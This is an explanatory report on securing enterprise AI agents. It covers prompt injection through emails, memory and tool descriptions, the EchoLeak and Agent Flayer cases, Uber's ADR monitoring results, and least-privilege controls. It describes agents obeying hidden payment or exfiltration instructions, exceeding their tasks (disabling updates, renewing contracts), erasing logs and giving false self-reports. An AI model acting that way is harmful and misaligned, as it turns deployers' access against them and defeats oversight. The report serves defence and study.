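# Making deployed enterprise AI agents more visible, controllable and resistant to exploitation

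## What enterprise AI agents are and how they are exploited

An enterprise AI agent is an AI model that a company has connected to its data and software, and that chooses and carries out steps towards a goal. Companies use such agents to draft and send email, update customer records, write code and process invoices. The organisation that puts an agent to work is its deployer, often a different company from the developer that trained the model. The International Data Corporation, a market research firm, puts the number of active agents in enterprises at 28.6 million in 2025 and projects more than 2.2 billion by 2030, according to Microsoft (2026) in a June post on attacks through agents' tools. Such a forecast depends heavily on what one counts as an agent, and the term has no settled definition, as Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) acknowledges. (The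 Forum is an industry body of large AI developers.)

Unlike older business software, agents do not follow steps written out beforehand. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) compares three ways of handling the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the vendor record, notices anything odd and decides whether to ask someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when the input falls outside them. An agent interprets the invoice and related correspondence, chooses among its tools and adapts when information is missing, at the speed of software. It may therefore continue when an employee would have asked someone and conventional software would have stopped.

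### The parts of an agent

An agent's model produces text but cannot open a mailbox or move money by itself. The harness is the software that gives the model its instructions, memory and tools and carries out the actions it requests. A tool is a function that the harness can run for the model, such as searching a vendor database or sending an email. Many companies connect agents to tools and data sources through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Memory is text that the harness saves during one task and supplies in a later one. Credentials are the keys and tokens that prove to other systems that the agent may act.

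An invoice agent, for example, might read suppliers' emails, check vendor records and make payments. In a January post on runtime checks, Microsoft (2026) describes a similar finance agent that starts work automatically whenever a message reaches the company's invoice mailbox.

An email arrives from a paper supplier with an invoice for £4,200. The harness combines the deployer's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, any saved notes about this supplier, and the email into one long text, and sends it to the model. The model responds with a tool call to look up the supplier in the vendor database. The harness runs the lookup, appends the result to the text and sends the longer text back. The model compares the figures and requests a payment. The harness submits that request to the payment system, which checks the agent's credentials and pays. The model then makes another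 tool call to send the supplier a confirmation, and the harness may save a note that this supplier bills monthly.

Beyond its training, the model has only that one growing text to work from, and every action it requests passes through the harness. The Frontier Model Forum points out that this makes the harness a natural place for logging and enforcement. But OpenAI warns that a harness provides no isolation of its own; isolation depends on the machine it runs on and the controls around it. A deployer may run the harness on its own servers or rent the whole platform from a provider. If it rents, the provider does much of the work of securing the service, but the deployer still decides which data the agent may access and what it is authorized to do.

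### Why an email can redirect a payment

Suppose the paper supplier's email comes from a fraudster who has broken into the supplier's mailbox. Below an ordinary invoice, the fraudster has added an instruction in white text on a white background, directing any AI system that handles the message to pay into a new bank account. A clerk would not see this text, but the harness copies it into the model's input with the rest of the email. If the model treats the instruction as part of its job, it requests a payment to the new account, and the harness sends the money using valid credentials.

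This is prompt injection, text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The text doesn't have to be hidden. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, notes that even a plain text file can carry an injection, and that images, audio and video may do so as models learn to process them. SecurityWeek relays a similar example from the security firm Bowbridge, in which an agent had to find the cheapest of several suppliers' quotes and one quote contained a malicious instruction.

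The weakness comes from how language models work. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with an older problem. For years attackers broke into websites by typing database commands into ordinary web forms. Badly written sites passed these commands to the database, which ran them. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the user's input separately so that the database engine cannot execute the input. A language model has no such separation. It takes a sequence of tokens (fragments of words) and predicts the next one. The deployer's instruction and the fraudster's differ in wording, position and any labels the harness has put around them, but nothing in the mechanism forces the model to obey the deployer's instruction and treat the fraudster's only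 as information.

David C argues from the design of current models that prompt injection may never be fully preventable in the way that database injection is. Developers train models to give the deployer's instructions priority, and trained models ignore many injections, though how many they ignore against a determined attacker has to be measured. But training doesn't guarantee protection the way parameterised queries do for databases. In its documentation for a product that monitors agents on employees' computers, Microsoft still warns that agents "can't reliably separate trusted content from hidden instructions".

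Obeying a stranger's instruction is harmful mainly because the agent has access that the stranger lacks, as when the invoice agent can log in to the payment system and the fraudster can't. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy, meaning a component with high privileges that someone with lower privileges can induce to act for them. Programmers can usually repair a confused deputy once they find it, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable". He therefore advises designers to assume that a successful injection gives the attacker direct use of every tool the agent has.

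The same pattern appears in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance that the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with cyber security agencies of the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one scenario, a company gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews that access only once, at the start. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow. The attacker can then use the agent to change contracts and approve payments, which an ordinary user could not do.

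An injection can manipulate the model without harming the company. When the invoice agent requests a fraudulent payment, no money is sent if the payment system rejects any account missing from the vendor file. For OpenAI, the main purpose of planning for attacks is to stop attempted actions from taking effect. Microsoft counts an injection as a vulnerability only if it affects security, such as by leaking data or causing an action the user did not intend.

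### Other ways to turn an agent

The invoice email is an indirect injection because it reaches the model in content that the agent reads while working. In a direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions in. A support chatbot on a company's public website is exposed to direct injection. Microsoft describes an attacker who questions such a chatbot to learn what tools and knowledge sources it has, then extracts customer records from them.

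The term prompt injection dates from 2022, and early work on it assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) gave the first systematic account of indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They argued that when an application retrieves outside text and feeds it to a model, processing that text resembles running a stranger's program. They classified the possible harms using categories from conventional computer security, including data theft, fraud, intrusion and denial of service. They also demonstrated attacks on Bing's chat service, code-completion tools and test applications built on GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. These qualitative demonstrations showed that the attacks could work but did not measure how often. The paper already describes much of what followed, including assistants that read a malicious email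 and send private data out, and injections that copy themselves into an application's memory.

Poisoned memory can affect what an agent does long after the attack. In a hypothetical example from Microsoft, a chief financial officer clicks a "summarise with AI" button on a blog post, which plants a preference for a certain cloud supplier in the assistant's memory. Weeks later, the assistant strongly recommends that supplier. Similarly, a deceptive email in March could lead the invoice agent to save a note that the paper supplier has changed banks, and the agent could rely on that note when making a payment in June. The June email would be genuine, and nobody would have reason to look back at the one from March.

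Attackers can also exploit an agent through its tools, because the model reads each tool's description to decide when and how to use it. In Microsoft's June example, a finance team adds an outside service to its invoice agent to validate suppliers' bank details. The team's service owner approves it without a separate security review. An attacker later hides an instruction in the service's description to attach a summary of the last thirty unpaid invoices to each request. The name and summary that people see stay the same, and in some configurations the change takes effect without fresh approval. When an analyst then asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent gives a sensible answer but also sends the invoice data to the attacker. The agent has permission for every step it takes. Microsoft describes this as a pattern seen against a growing range of agents in 2026, but identifies no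 victim.

An attacker who steals an agent's credentials does not have to deceive a model. Agents identify themselves to other systems with secret keys or tokens, and the Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can steal these where companies leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among several agents or store them badly. Someone holding the invoice agent's key can call the payment system directly, without going through the model, so training the model cannot prevent the attack.

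Security teams commonly sort these dangers by a list from OWASP, a non-profit body known for its rankings of software weaknesses. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) announced the list in December 2025 in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. Its first entry is the hijacking of an agent's goal, which covers the invoice email. Other entries are poisoned memory, compromised suppliers of tools, abused identities and privileges, misuse of legitimate tools, and unexpected execution of code. The list also includes forged messages between agents, failures that spread from one system to the next, people trusting an agent's explanations too readily, and "rogue agents", which may need no attacker. Sotiropoulos and colleagues insist that these risks are not theoretical, and they name an actual product or incident for six of the ten. Their example for the first entry is a flaw that researchers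 found before any known attacker did.

### EchoLeak

That flaw, EchoLeak, affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Outlook, Word, Teams and other Office programs. Researchers at the start-up Aim Security discovered it in January 2025 and reported it privately. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral (2025) reconstruct an attack by an outsider who has no account at the company, cannot query Copilot and can only send an employee an email. Copilot can read any mail and files that the employee can read, so the attacker could steal any of them.

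The victim did not have to click on anything. When the employee next asked Copilot a work question, its search could bring in the attacker's email alongside internal documents. Hidden instructions in the email then made Copilot put confidential data into a web address in its answer, and the chat window contacted that address automatically, much as a web page loads its pictures. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, quotes Aim's co-founder Adir Gruss, who described Copilot as scanning emails in the background. On Reddy and Gujral's account, however, the employee did have to use Copilot at some point, though this is likely because people use it daily at work.

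Microsoft had prepared for such attacks by giving Copilot a classifier to detect injections, a filter that removed outside links from answers, and a restriction on the sites from which the chat window could load content. The researchers bypassed all three. Copilot could not send email on its own in this attack, but read access and one overlooked path to the outside were enough for the attack to succeed.

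Microsoft took five months to fix the flaw. Gruss called this very long for a flaw of this kind and attributed it partly to the flaw's novelty, because the right teams at Microsoft first had to learn what it was. According to Goldman, a first attempt in April was incomplete, and Microsoft found related problems in May. The company then finished the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install, and the public learned of the flaw on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral report that Copilot now removes certain links and embedded images from outside content, and that Microsoft reportedly added options to keep external messages out of Copilot's material in some settings. These measures close routes into and out of the system but do not change how the model handles mixed text.

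Opinions differ on how serious and how new EchoLeak was. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) lists two official severity scores out of ten, 9.3 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database, and records that Microsoft knew of no exploitation against customers. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of a prompt injection "weaponized" to steal data from a production system. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) considers it an extended variant of an attack already familiar from a dozen products. He attributes all of these attacks to one combination, which he calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Willison's account of the mechanism is more convincing, although the absence of a click was new, and "weaponized" is a strong word for an attack with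 no known victims. EchoLeak is good evidence that an email could get past a well-resourced company's layered defences, but it doesn't show how often criminals attempt such attacks. A year later, in June 2026, The Next Web reported on SearchLeak, another flaw in the same product, which could have exposed emails, calendar entries and files after one click on a genuine Microsoft link.

### Visible, controllable, resistant to exploitation

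Deployers need three separate things from an agent like this. The first is visibility, which means knowing which agents exist, for whom they act, what they did and what changed as a result. The finance department would need to know that the invoice agent is running and who is responsible for it, and be able to trace any bank transfer back through the tool call and the vendor lookup to the email that started it. A company can lose track of what an agent is doing without noticing. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a relative of EchoLeak in which a crafted email caused ChatGPT's research agent to send out data from a connected inbox. The request left from the provider's servers, so the company's monitoring of its own computers might not detect it.

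Controllability means being able to set, enforce, narrow and withdraw what an agent may do, and to stop it. A spending limit provides only part of this control. In an example from OpenAI, an invoice agent finds that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoice processing can continue. The vendor is approved and the amount is within the limit, but renewal would commit the company to a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do. Full control would confine the agent to its task and send the new commitment to a person for approval.

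Exploitation resistance is how hard it is for an outsider to turn an agent against its owner, and how little the outsider gains by succeeding. The first part depends on how likely the model is to fall for the fraudster's email. The second depends on the blast radius, which is the harm the agent can still cause with all enforced controls in place. An invoice agent that can pay only into accounts already on file has a smaller blast radius than one that can add new accounts, even if the same email deceives both.

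An agent can be visible, controllable or resistant to exploitation without being the other two. An invoice agent with a complete log can still pay a fraudster overnight, and the money may have passed through several banks before anyone reads the entry. The log may not even look suspicious. In a procurement scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, the attacker acts under the agent's trusted identity, so the records appear legitimate. If an agent can pay only known accounts, and only up to £5,000, a fraudster's email can still deceive it into paying a genuine supplier twice or revealing a competing supplier's prices in its confirmation message. An agent that one department set up on its own might run on a model that hardly ever follows injected instructions, but the security team can't switch it off if they don't know it exists.

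### Four views of where security should come from

One approach relies mainly on monitoring agents closely enough to catch an attack before or soon after it does harm. A second limits each agent's access to what its current task needs, so that a deceived agent can do little. A third uses training, and filters that recognise injected instructions, to make the model harder to deceive. Model developers put much of their own effort into this. A fourth assumes that some deception will succeed, and designs the whole system so that untrusted text cannot trigger a consequential action, however the model interprets that text.

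These views rest on a distinction between probabilistic and deterministic controls. A probabilistic control, such as a trained filter, usually but not always catches an attack. A deterministic control is a rule that ordinary software enforces outside the model, such as allowing payments only to accounts on file, with the same result whatever text the model produces. Microsoft prefers deterministic controls where they are available. It also uses probabilistic ones to make attacks more difficult because, it says, no one yet has a deterministic way to detect an injection.

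Most organisations combine all four approaches. Microsoft advises developers to combine cleaning and isolating outside content with monitoring behaviour and enforcing policy, and to assume that injection is inevitable. Opinions differ on which measure to rely on when the others fail. David C would put most design effort into deterministic limits on what the system can do, and would not use a language model where the remaining risk is intolerable. The Frontier Model Forum also advises against relying on detection alone, but it doubts that deterministic controls by themselves can keep an agent both secure and useful, and recommends adding trained classifiers.

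## The case for watching agents closely

People who would put monitoring first argue that every other protection depends on it. A security team can't narrow an agent's access, switch it off or investigate what it did if nobody on the team knows it exists. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make this argument at length in *Visibility into AI Agents*. They define visibility as information about who uses AI agents, and where, why and how they use them. They wrote mainly with governments and regulators in mind, but most of their reasoning also applies inside a single company.

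One reason to watch agents closely is that their failures are hard to predict. A developer can test a model before release, but customers then connect it to new tools, train it further and give it their own instructions, so two agents built on the same model may behave differently. The Australian Signals Directorate imagines an agent with the goal of keeping a system running as continuously as possible, which might turn off security updates because installing them requires a restart. Few companies would think to forbid that in advance, but someone watching the agent's actions could notice it.

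Other failures become apparent only across many decisions. Chan and colleagues describe an agent that screens and interviews job applicants, decides whom to hire and later assesses the new employees' performance. A bias in its choices might not be obvious in any single case, and could become entrenched over several years before anyone looked at the pattern.

Some controls limit even agents that the company does not know about. For example, a payment system that rejects accounts missing from the vendor file will reject them even when the request comes from an agent the security team has never heard of. But the company is unlikely to add such a rule until it realises that agents are making payments, and the rule does not protect documents that an unknown agent reads elsewhere.

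Companies already accept this reasoning when they delegate work to people. Employers supervise staff and review their performance, and shareholders rely on audits. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents are in one respect easier to oversee than employees, because their designers can make them record their activity automatically. But agents work at a speed and scale that ordinary supervision can't match.

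Chan and colleagues propose agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. An identifier marks an action as coming from an AI agent, or from one particular agent. It could be a short header on a request to a bank's payment service, linked to an "agent card" that lists the agent's tools, its test results and the people responsible for it. The bank could then refuse requests from agents that don't meet its security standards.

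In real-time monitoring, software checks an agent's activity as it happens and flags or blocks anything suspicious. The company doesn't have to store the activity. This works best for clear rules, such as a spending cap or a ban on certain tools, because the software has to assess each action immediately. Activity logs help with problems that nobody could have recognised at the time. Chan and colleagues described these measures without testing them or calling for their immediate adoption, and asked for more research on feasibility and side effects.

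### Finding agents and recording who owns them

Employees can start using agents without asking anyone, and strict bans may encourage them to do so quietly. Someone in finance might install an agent on a laptop, give an outside agent permission to read the company mailbox, or switch on an agent feature in software the company already pays for. Each leaves different evidence. An installed agent leaves program files and saved sessions on the laptop, and its calls to a model provider cross the company's network. An outside agent with mailbox access appears in the company's identity system as an application with permission to read mail. If that agent runs entirely on a vendor's servers, the permission may be the only evidence, so a search of laptops and network traffic would miss it.

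Network traffic can also be hard to interpret. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents, 13 of them enterprise products, as of the end of 2025. Only seven publish the stable names and network addresses that would let a website recognise them. Six present themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs each web request cryptographically so the receiving site can verify where it came from. The identifiers that Chan and colleagues proposed are therefore feasible, but few developers provide them.

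The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a registry of approved agents, each with its own cryptographic identity. Company systems should refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry, and the security team should periodically compare the registry with the agents actually running. Refusing access can also help find unapproved agents, since an employee whose agent suddenly stops working is likely to contact the IT department. This doesn't work when an agent uses the employee's own login, because its requests then look like the employee's, which is one reason to give agents separate credentials. The comparison can also find registered agents that nobody uses any more but whose keys still work.

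OpenAI advises keeping a record of each agent, including pilots, that lists its accountable owner, its business purpose, the systems and data it can reach, and the actions it can take. The invoice agent's record might name the head of accounts payable as owner and give its purpose as paying approved supplier invoices. It would list the invoice mailbox, the vendor database and the payment system, along with the agent's ability to send email and make payments. OpenAI also recommends keeping a similar inventory of tools, with an owner and an expected effect for each, and reviewing a tool again whenever it gains a new action or destination.

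Even a careful inventory can be incomplete, because some agents start other agents to handle parts of a task. In 2024 Chan and colleagues knew of no method for determining when an agent had done this. A company that stops the original agent may leave its sub-agents running.

### Linking a request to its effect

An inventory lists which agents exist. To find out what an agent did at a given time, a company also needs a trace, which is a set of linked records that follows one piece of work from the person or event that started it, through each tool call, to the final effect. Each step is recorded with its own identifier and that of the step that led to it, so an investigator can work backwards from a payment to the email that prompted it. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for tracing conventional software, links its records in this way.

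OpenAI gives a minimum list of what to collect for agents. Suppose the fraudster's email has deceived the invoice agent into requesting a payment to a new account, and the payment system has refused. A record that meets OpenAI's minimum might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 12 November 2026, 09:14:07 |
| Started by | New message in the invoice mailbox, under the authority of the head of accounts payable |
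| Agent and task | Invoice agent, version 3.2; task 20931, process supplier invoice |
| Content read | Email 88412 (outside sender, text not copied); vendor record 5530 |
| Tool call | Pay £4,200 to account ending 7719 |
| Destination | Payment system |
| Rule applied | Pay only accounts in the vendor record |
| Approval | None requested |
| Decision | Refused: account ending 7719 is not in the vendor record |
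| Effect | No money sent |
| Linked records | Previous step: vendor lookup 20931-3; payment system entry P-66120 |

A company usually has to assemble such a record from several places. Its network records would show that the invoice agent's server contacted the payment system at 09:14. If the request passed through a gateway (a checkpoint between agents and the systems they use), the record might also include the requested action and the credentials, but it would not identify the email that prompted the request. Network records also omit anything that happens entirely on a vendor's servers.

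Records from the computer an agent runs on, which security teams call an endpoint, show which programs ran, which files they opened and whether the machine was in a normal state. Security teams already collect these records with endpoint detection and response tools, but those tools predate AI agents. *ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) explains that they can record an agent writing a file, but not what the user asked for or how the model arrived at that step. Saving a configuration file and stealing a password can therefore look much the same.

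The harness has the fullest record of the agent's side, including the email, the vendor lookup, the model's written reasoning and the payment request. But the Australian Signals Directorate warns that tools may act outside an agent's monitoring, so this record may not include what happened after the request. The company needs the payment system's own entry to establish whether money moved.

Gateways would be more useful if agents sent them more context. Li and colleagues suggest adding a field to the Model Context Protocol that would carry the user's original request and the model's reasoning with each tool call. A gateway could then compare the action with its stated purpose. However, more systems would receive the text of employees' requests.

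Recording everything can make logs hard to use. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that long chains of reasoning produce very large logs, much of which is repetitive or loosely structured. When several agents share a job, with one planning, another retrieving data and another making payments, the evidence may also be spread across separate logs that are difficult to match.

### Detecting attacks at Uber

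A log helps prevent harm only if a person or software reads it in time. Uber built a system for this called Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR). Li and colleagues report on more than ten months of its use on employees' MacBooks. It has reached over 7,200 machines and processes more than 10,000 agent sessions a day.

A small program on each laptop, called the sensor, runs once an hour and takes about 0.18 seconds. It reads the session files saved by three coding tools (Cursor, Cline and Claude Code) and reconstructs the user's request, the model's reasoning, each tool call and its result, and the other tools and software available to the agent. The system can then compare what the employee asked for with what the agent did. If someone asks for a summary of a ticket in Jira, a system for tracking tasks, and the agent reads the laptop's login keys and contacts an outside website, the mismatch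 is a strong sign of an attack.

Having a capable model examine every session in depth would be expensive, so ADR works in two stages. The first model quickly checks each session, dismisses the clearly harmless ones and passes the rest to a second model for investigation. The second model can read a tool's source code to see what the tool really does, look up known attack techniques and check company policy. In the published tests, the first stage used GPT-4o and the second used Claude Sonnet 4, both well behind the best models of late 2026.

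Before deployment, a separate component called the Explorer generates new attacks and tests them in an isolated environment. It scores each attack as F = ε × σ × τ^1.2, where ε is how far the attack progresses, σ is how harmless it appears and τ is how much damage it could do. The exponent gives damage extra weight. The Explorer keeps the highest-scoring attacks, alters them and tests them again, then adds its findings to the reference library that the second stage uses.

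Li and colleagues tested the detector on ADR-Bench, a set of 302 tasks based on Uber's experience, 42 of which contain an attack or a breach of company policy. ADR detected 28 of the 42, or 67%, and raised no false alarms on the 260 harmless tasks. Three competing detectors caught between 8 and 17 and raised 30 to 40 false alarms each. Uber's team designed both the benchmark and ADR, so AgentDojo, a public benchmark built by other researchers, is a fairer comparison. Its attacks are malicious instructions hidden in emails, web pages and the results of tool calls, much like those in the fraudster's invoice. ADR detected all 38 attacks there, with three false alarms on 55 harmless tasks. ALRPHFS, the best competitor overall, caught 32 and also raised three false alarms. Meta's LlamaFirewall caught 37 but raised 21 false alarms.

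Both benchmarks use fixed sets of tasks, and neither measures how ADR would perform against an attacker who studied it and adapted. In ADR-Bench, the detector caught only one of five attacks that abused an agent's permissions or identity, probably because such attacks look most like ordinary work.

The two-stage design saves a modest amount of money. On ADR-Bench the average cost was 2.4 cents per task, against 3.1 cents when every task went straight to the second stage. If Uber's sessions cost the same as benchmark tasks, 10,000 sessions a day would cost about $240 with the quick first-stage check and $310 without it. Removing the check also raised the detection rate from 67% to about 80%, so the first stage was dismissing some real attacks as harmless. The better reason to keep it is that it saves time for the people who review alerts. Without it, ADR raised two false alarms on the 260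 harmless tasks, which would mean roughly 77 a day at 10,000 harmless sessions.

Results were less clear-cut in daily use than on the benchmarks. Of the alerts that reached Uber's analysts, 34% were genuine problems, 17% were real but harmless activity such as internal security tests, and 49% were false positives. Many of the false positives came from long, complicated sessions involving large codebases. The most common genuine problem was an employee or agent sending a password or key outside the company. ADR found hundreds of these exposures, in 26 categories.

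But by the time an alert appeared, the password had often already been sent, and there were too many alerts for people to review. Uber therefore added a simpler check that scans each prompt for text with the pattern or randomness of a password and can block the prompt before Cursor or Claude Code sends it. Li and colleagues report that 206 of the 212 credentials this check flagged were real, a precision of 97.2%, but they don't estimate how many passwords it missed.

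ADR is good evidence that a large company can monitor agents at this scale and find real mistakes. It is weaker evidence on deliberate attacks, because the multi-stage attacks Li and colleagues say it caught were exercises and simulations. Its sensor also reads only three tools' files on laptops, so it would not detect an invoice agent running on a server.

### Reconstructing an incident

When detection fails or comes too late, the company still has to work out what happened. The invoice agent, for example, saved a false note about a supplier's bank account in March and relied on it in June. With a trace that includes changes to memory, an investigator could follow the June payment back to the note and the note back to the deceptive email behind it, then search for other payments that relied on the same note.

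A company can reliably investigate what an agent did only if it has kept the records. Chan and colleagues argue that companies may need to keep logs well after an agent has stopped running, because its effects can appear later or a new agent may inherit its memory. Running the agent again is a poor substitute for logs because, as the Australian Signals Directorate notes, identical prompts can produce different actions, partly because models generate text with some randomness.

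Li and colleagues tested whether ADR could reconstruct an attack by staging Agent Flayer, which outside security researchers had published. A malicious email automatically created a Jira ticket with hidden instructions. When a programmer's agent read the ticket, the instructions made it collect passwords from local files and send them to an outside address. ADR identified the injection, the access to the passwords and the transfer, and linked them as parts of one attack. With separate alerts, an analyst would have had to work out the connection.

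Investigators also have to establish how much harm an attack did. OpenAI advises judging an incident's severity by what changed, what is still active and which other agents may be exposed. The refused payment in the sample record is worth investigating because the agent followed a fraudster's instruction, but a completed payment would have been much more serious.

### What developers disclose and what the law requires

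A company that buys an agent depends on the developer for much of this information. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of the 30 agents they studied. Eight of the 45 were about safety, such as test results and protections against harmful actions. They found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Enterprise products had the largest share missing, at 69 of 104.

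Their findings on monitoring matter more to a deployer. Ten of the 30 agents provide detailed records of their actions along with the model's reasoning, and six provide only a summary of the reasoning. Twelve either offer no way to monitor usage or only notify users when they reach a limit. For many of the enterprise products, Staufer and colleagues could not tell whether a customer can monitor individual runs.

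The index relies on public documents and some demonstrations, so a missing entry doesn't prove a feature is missing. Enterprise vendors may share more with paying customers. Staufer and colleagues gave the companies four weeks to correct their entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A deployer should ask about logs before signing a contract, since it often can't find the answer in public documents.

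The European Union's AI Act requires some record-keeping, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 12*, in the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the Act, requires these systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people recognise when a system presents a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor it in use. The article lists specific fields to log only for certain biometric systems, and doesn't specify whether other systems must record every tool call.

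According to the European Commission's page on *Article 26*, deployers of high-risk systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. They must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system on them. Providers of high-risk systems must keep logs for the same minimum period.

None of these duties applies yet. EU legislators postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in the Official Journal in July 2026. They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, listed in Annex I. One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, only one of the standards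 for high-risk systems had appeared by then, on quality management. The hiring agent that Chan and colleagues describe would fall under Annex III, but an agent that only pays suppliers would probably fall outside both lists, so its deployer would still be largely free to choose whether to keep good logs.

### Private data and altered logs

Close monitoring reduces privacy. The invoice agent's log could contain bank details and business correspondence, and the log of an employee's personal assistant might amount to a record of that person's working day. Chan and colleagues point out that as agents take over more of what people do, information about agents becomes information about their users. They warn that governments or the companies running agents could use it for unjustified surveillance. A large store of prompts and documents would also attract thieves.

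One reply is to store less. OpenAI recommends keeping references and decisions but removing or protecting the content behind them. The sample record, for example, includes the email's number but not its text. Chan and colleagues would record more detail for riskier tasks. They would also let most people see only totals and require investigators to give a reason for opening an identifiable record. According to Li and colleagues, Uber removes passwords from stored records where it can, allows only security staff to see the records and keeps the data for 13 months.

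These measures reduce the problem, but they make detection harder. ADR can spot a suspicious mismatch only because it reads the employee's request and the model's reasoning, which are among the most private parts of the session. With real-time monitoring, a company could analyse the full text as it arrives and then store only a short record. But it would lose material that might matter in a later investigation, such as the exact wording of the March email if nobody had kept a copy. I expect the right balance to differ between an agent that makes payments and one that helps staff draft memos.

 

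The other objection is that a compromised agent might alter the evidence against it. In a scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate, a company gives an agent broad permission to change files so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it to.

The agencies propose running agents where they have no permission to write to the logs, and holding any request to delete records until a person approves it. Separate software would write the entries, and an injected instruction to erase them would fail even if the model tried to follow it. This is easier to arrange on a company server than on a laptop. ADR's sensor reads files saved by the agent's own tool, and it may do so up to an hour after the event. An agent able to edit those files could change them first. Li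 and colleagues do not discuss this possibility.

A protected log can still contain false statements, because the model's stated reason for a payment is only text it generated. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore recommends several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs. If the invoice agent reports that it paid the paper supplier, the payment system's entry will show which account received the money.

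## The case for limiting what agents may do

Limits on an agent's authority can prevent a loss, whereas the payment system's entry can only show afterwards that £4,200 went to a fraudster. The case for putting limits first assumes that any agent will sometimes misread a document, misunderstand its task or follow a stranger's instruction, so the harm depends on which actions it can complete. A rule that blocks payments to accounts missing from the vendor file works whether the model was deceived, confused or pursuing a goal nobody gave it, even if nobody recognises the attack. Monitoring works only if the monitor recognises the attack, and training only if the model resists it, while attackers can keep changing the wording.

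Tests by NVIDIA's AI Red Team support this view. *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of the team's work on agents ranging from simple coding tools to always-on assistants. The agents the team could exploit usually answered people who should not have had access to them, ran any code, contacted any outside address, or kept passwords and keys in readable form. The most common defence was an instruction telling the model to avoid risky behaviour, sometimes with a second model checking the first. The testers got past this by posing as administrators, escalating their requests gradually, and hiding the harmful step in routine work such as installing a software library. Restrictions on outgoing network traffic made their attacks slower and less reliable.

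NVIDIA gives no counts, so we can't tell from its account how much each control helped. NVIDIA also makes OpenShell, one of the isolated environments it recommends. *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* (Jadhav, 2026) reports that OpenShell is now part of a broader NVIDIA platform for controlling agents.

Security engineers use the term least privilege for giving an agent only the access its current task needs, and only for as long as it needs it. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of a calendar assistant that breaks this principle because it can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. The agencies go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. An invoice agent that pays suppliers on its own is hard to reconcile with that advice.

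### Measuring what an agent can do

In August 2026, OpenAI proposed three measures for comparing agents. Suppose the invoice agent can read the whole invoice mailbox and every vendor record, email anyone, and make payments. The payment system allows payments only to accounts on file, up to £5,000 each.

| Measure | Meaning | For the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable surface | The data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and the destinations it can reach | All invoice emails and vendor records; payments; email to any address |
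| Effective blast radius | The harm still possible after enforced controls | Duplicate payments to genuine suppliers; prices or bank details emailed to outsiders |
| Maximum completed effect | The most consequential outcome before someone or something else must make an independent decision | Any number of £5,000 payments to suppliers on file |

The last row shows a weakness in the £5,000 limit. If the agent made 200 payments of £5,000 overnight, the company would lose £1 million without anyone making another decision. Requiring a person's approval for any payment that takes the day's total above £20,000 would cap the daily loss from unapproved payments at that amount. The reachable surface would stay the same, because the agent could still read and email as much as before. Restricting its email to addresses in the vendor file would reduce both the surface and the blast radius.

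Read access also matters, because a company can't take back leaked information. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that summarises customer cases and drafts replies. If a person must approve each reply, the agent can't send a harmful one on its own, but it has already read the sensitive records and might disclose them by another route. No formula defines the three measures, and two security teams could reasonably judge the same agent differently. Their main use is to make a team consider what an agent could finish before anyone intervened.

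### From an incoming email to a payment

Least privilege requires the payment system to identify which agent is calling, for whom and for what task. OpenAI describes a sequence of steps for doing this. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) also describes one, in a proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The two accounts are not independent, since one of the proposal's six authors works at OpenAI.

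The first step is to give each agent its own identity. Kasselman and colleagues propose exactly one identifier per agent and a short-lived credential tied to a cryptographic key, so that the agent can prove the identifier is its own. Before issuing the credential, the company can check that the agent's software is unaltered and running in the right place. Kasselman and colleagues reject the fixed keys that many programs still use. The agent also should not use an employee's login, because it could then do everything that employee can.

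When the supplier's email arrives, the company's identity service creates a task and issues a token for it. The token identifies the agent, the person or system it acts for, and the permitted purpose. For the invoice agent, that person would be the head of accounts payable. The supplier has no authority over the company's money, and the token should not give the supplier any just because its email started the task.

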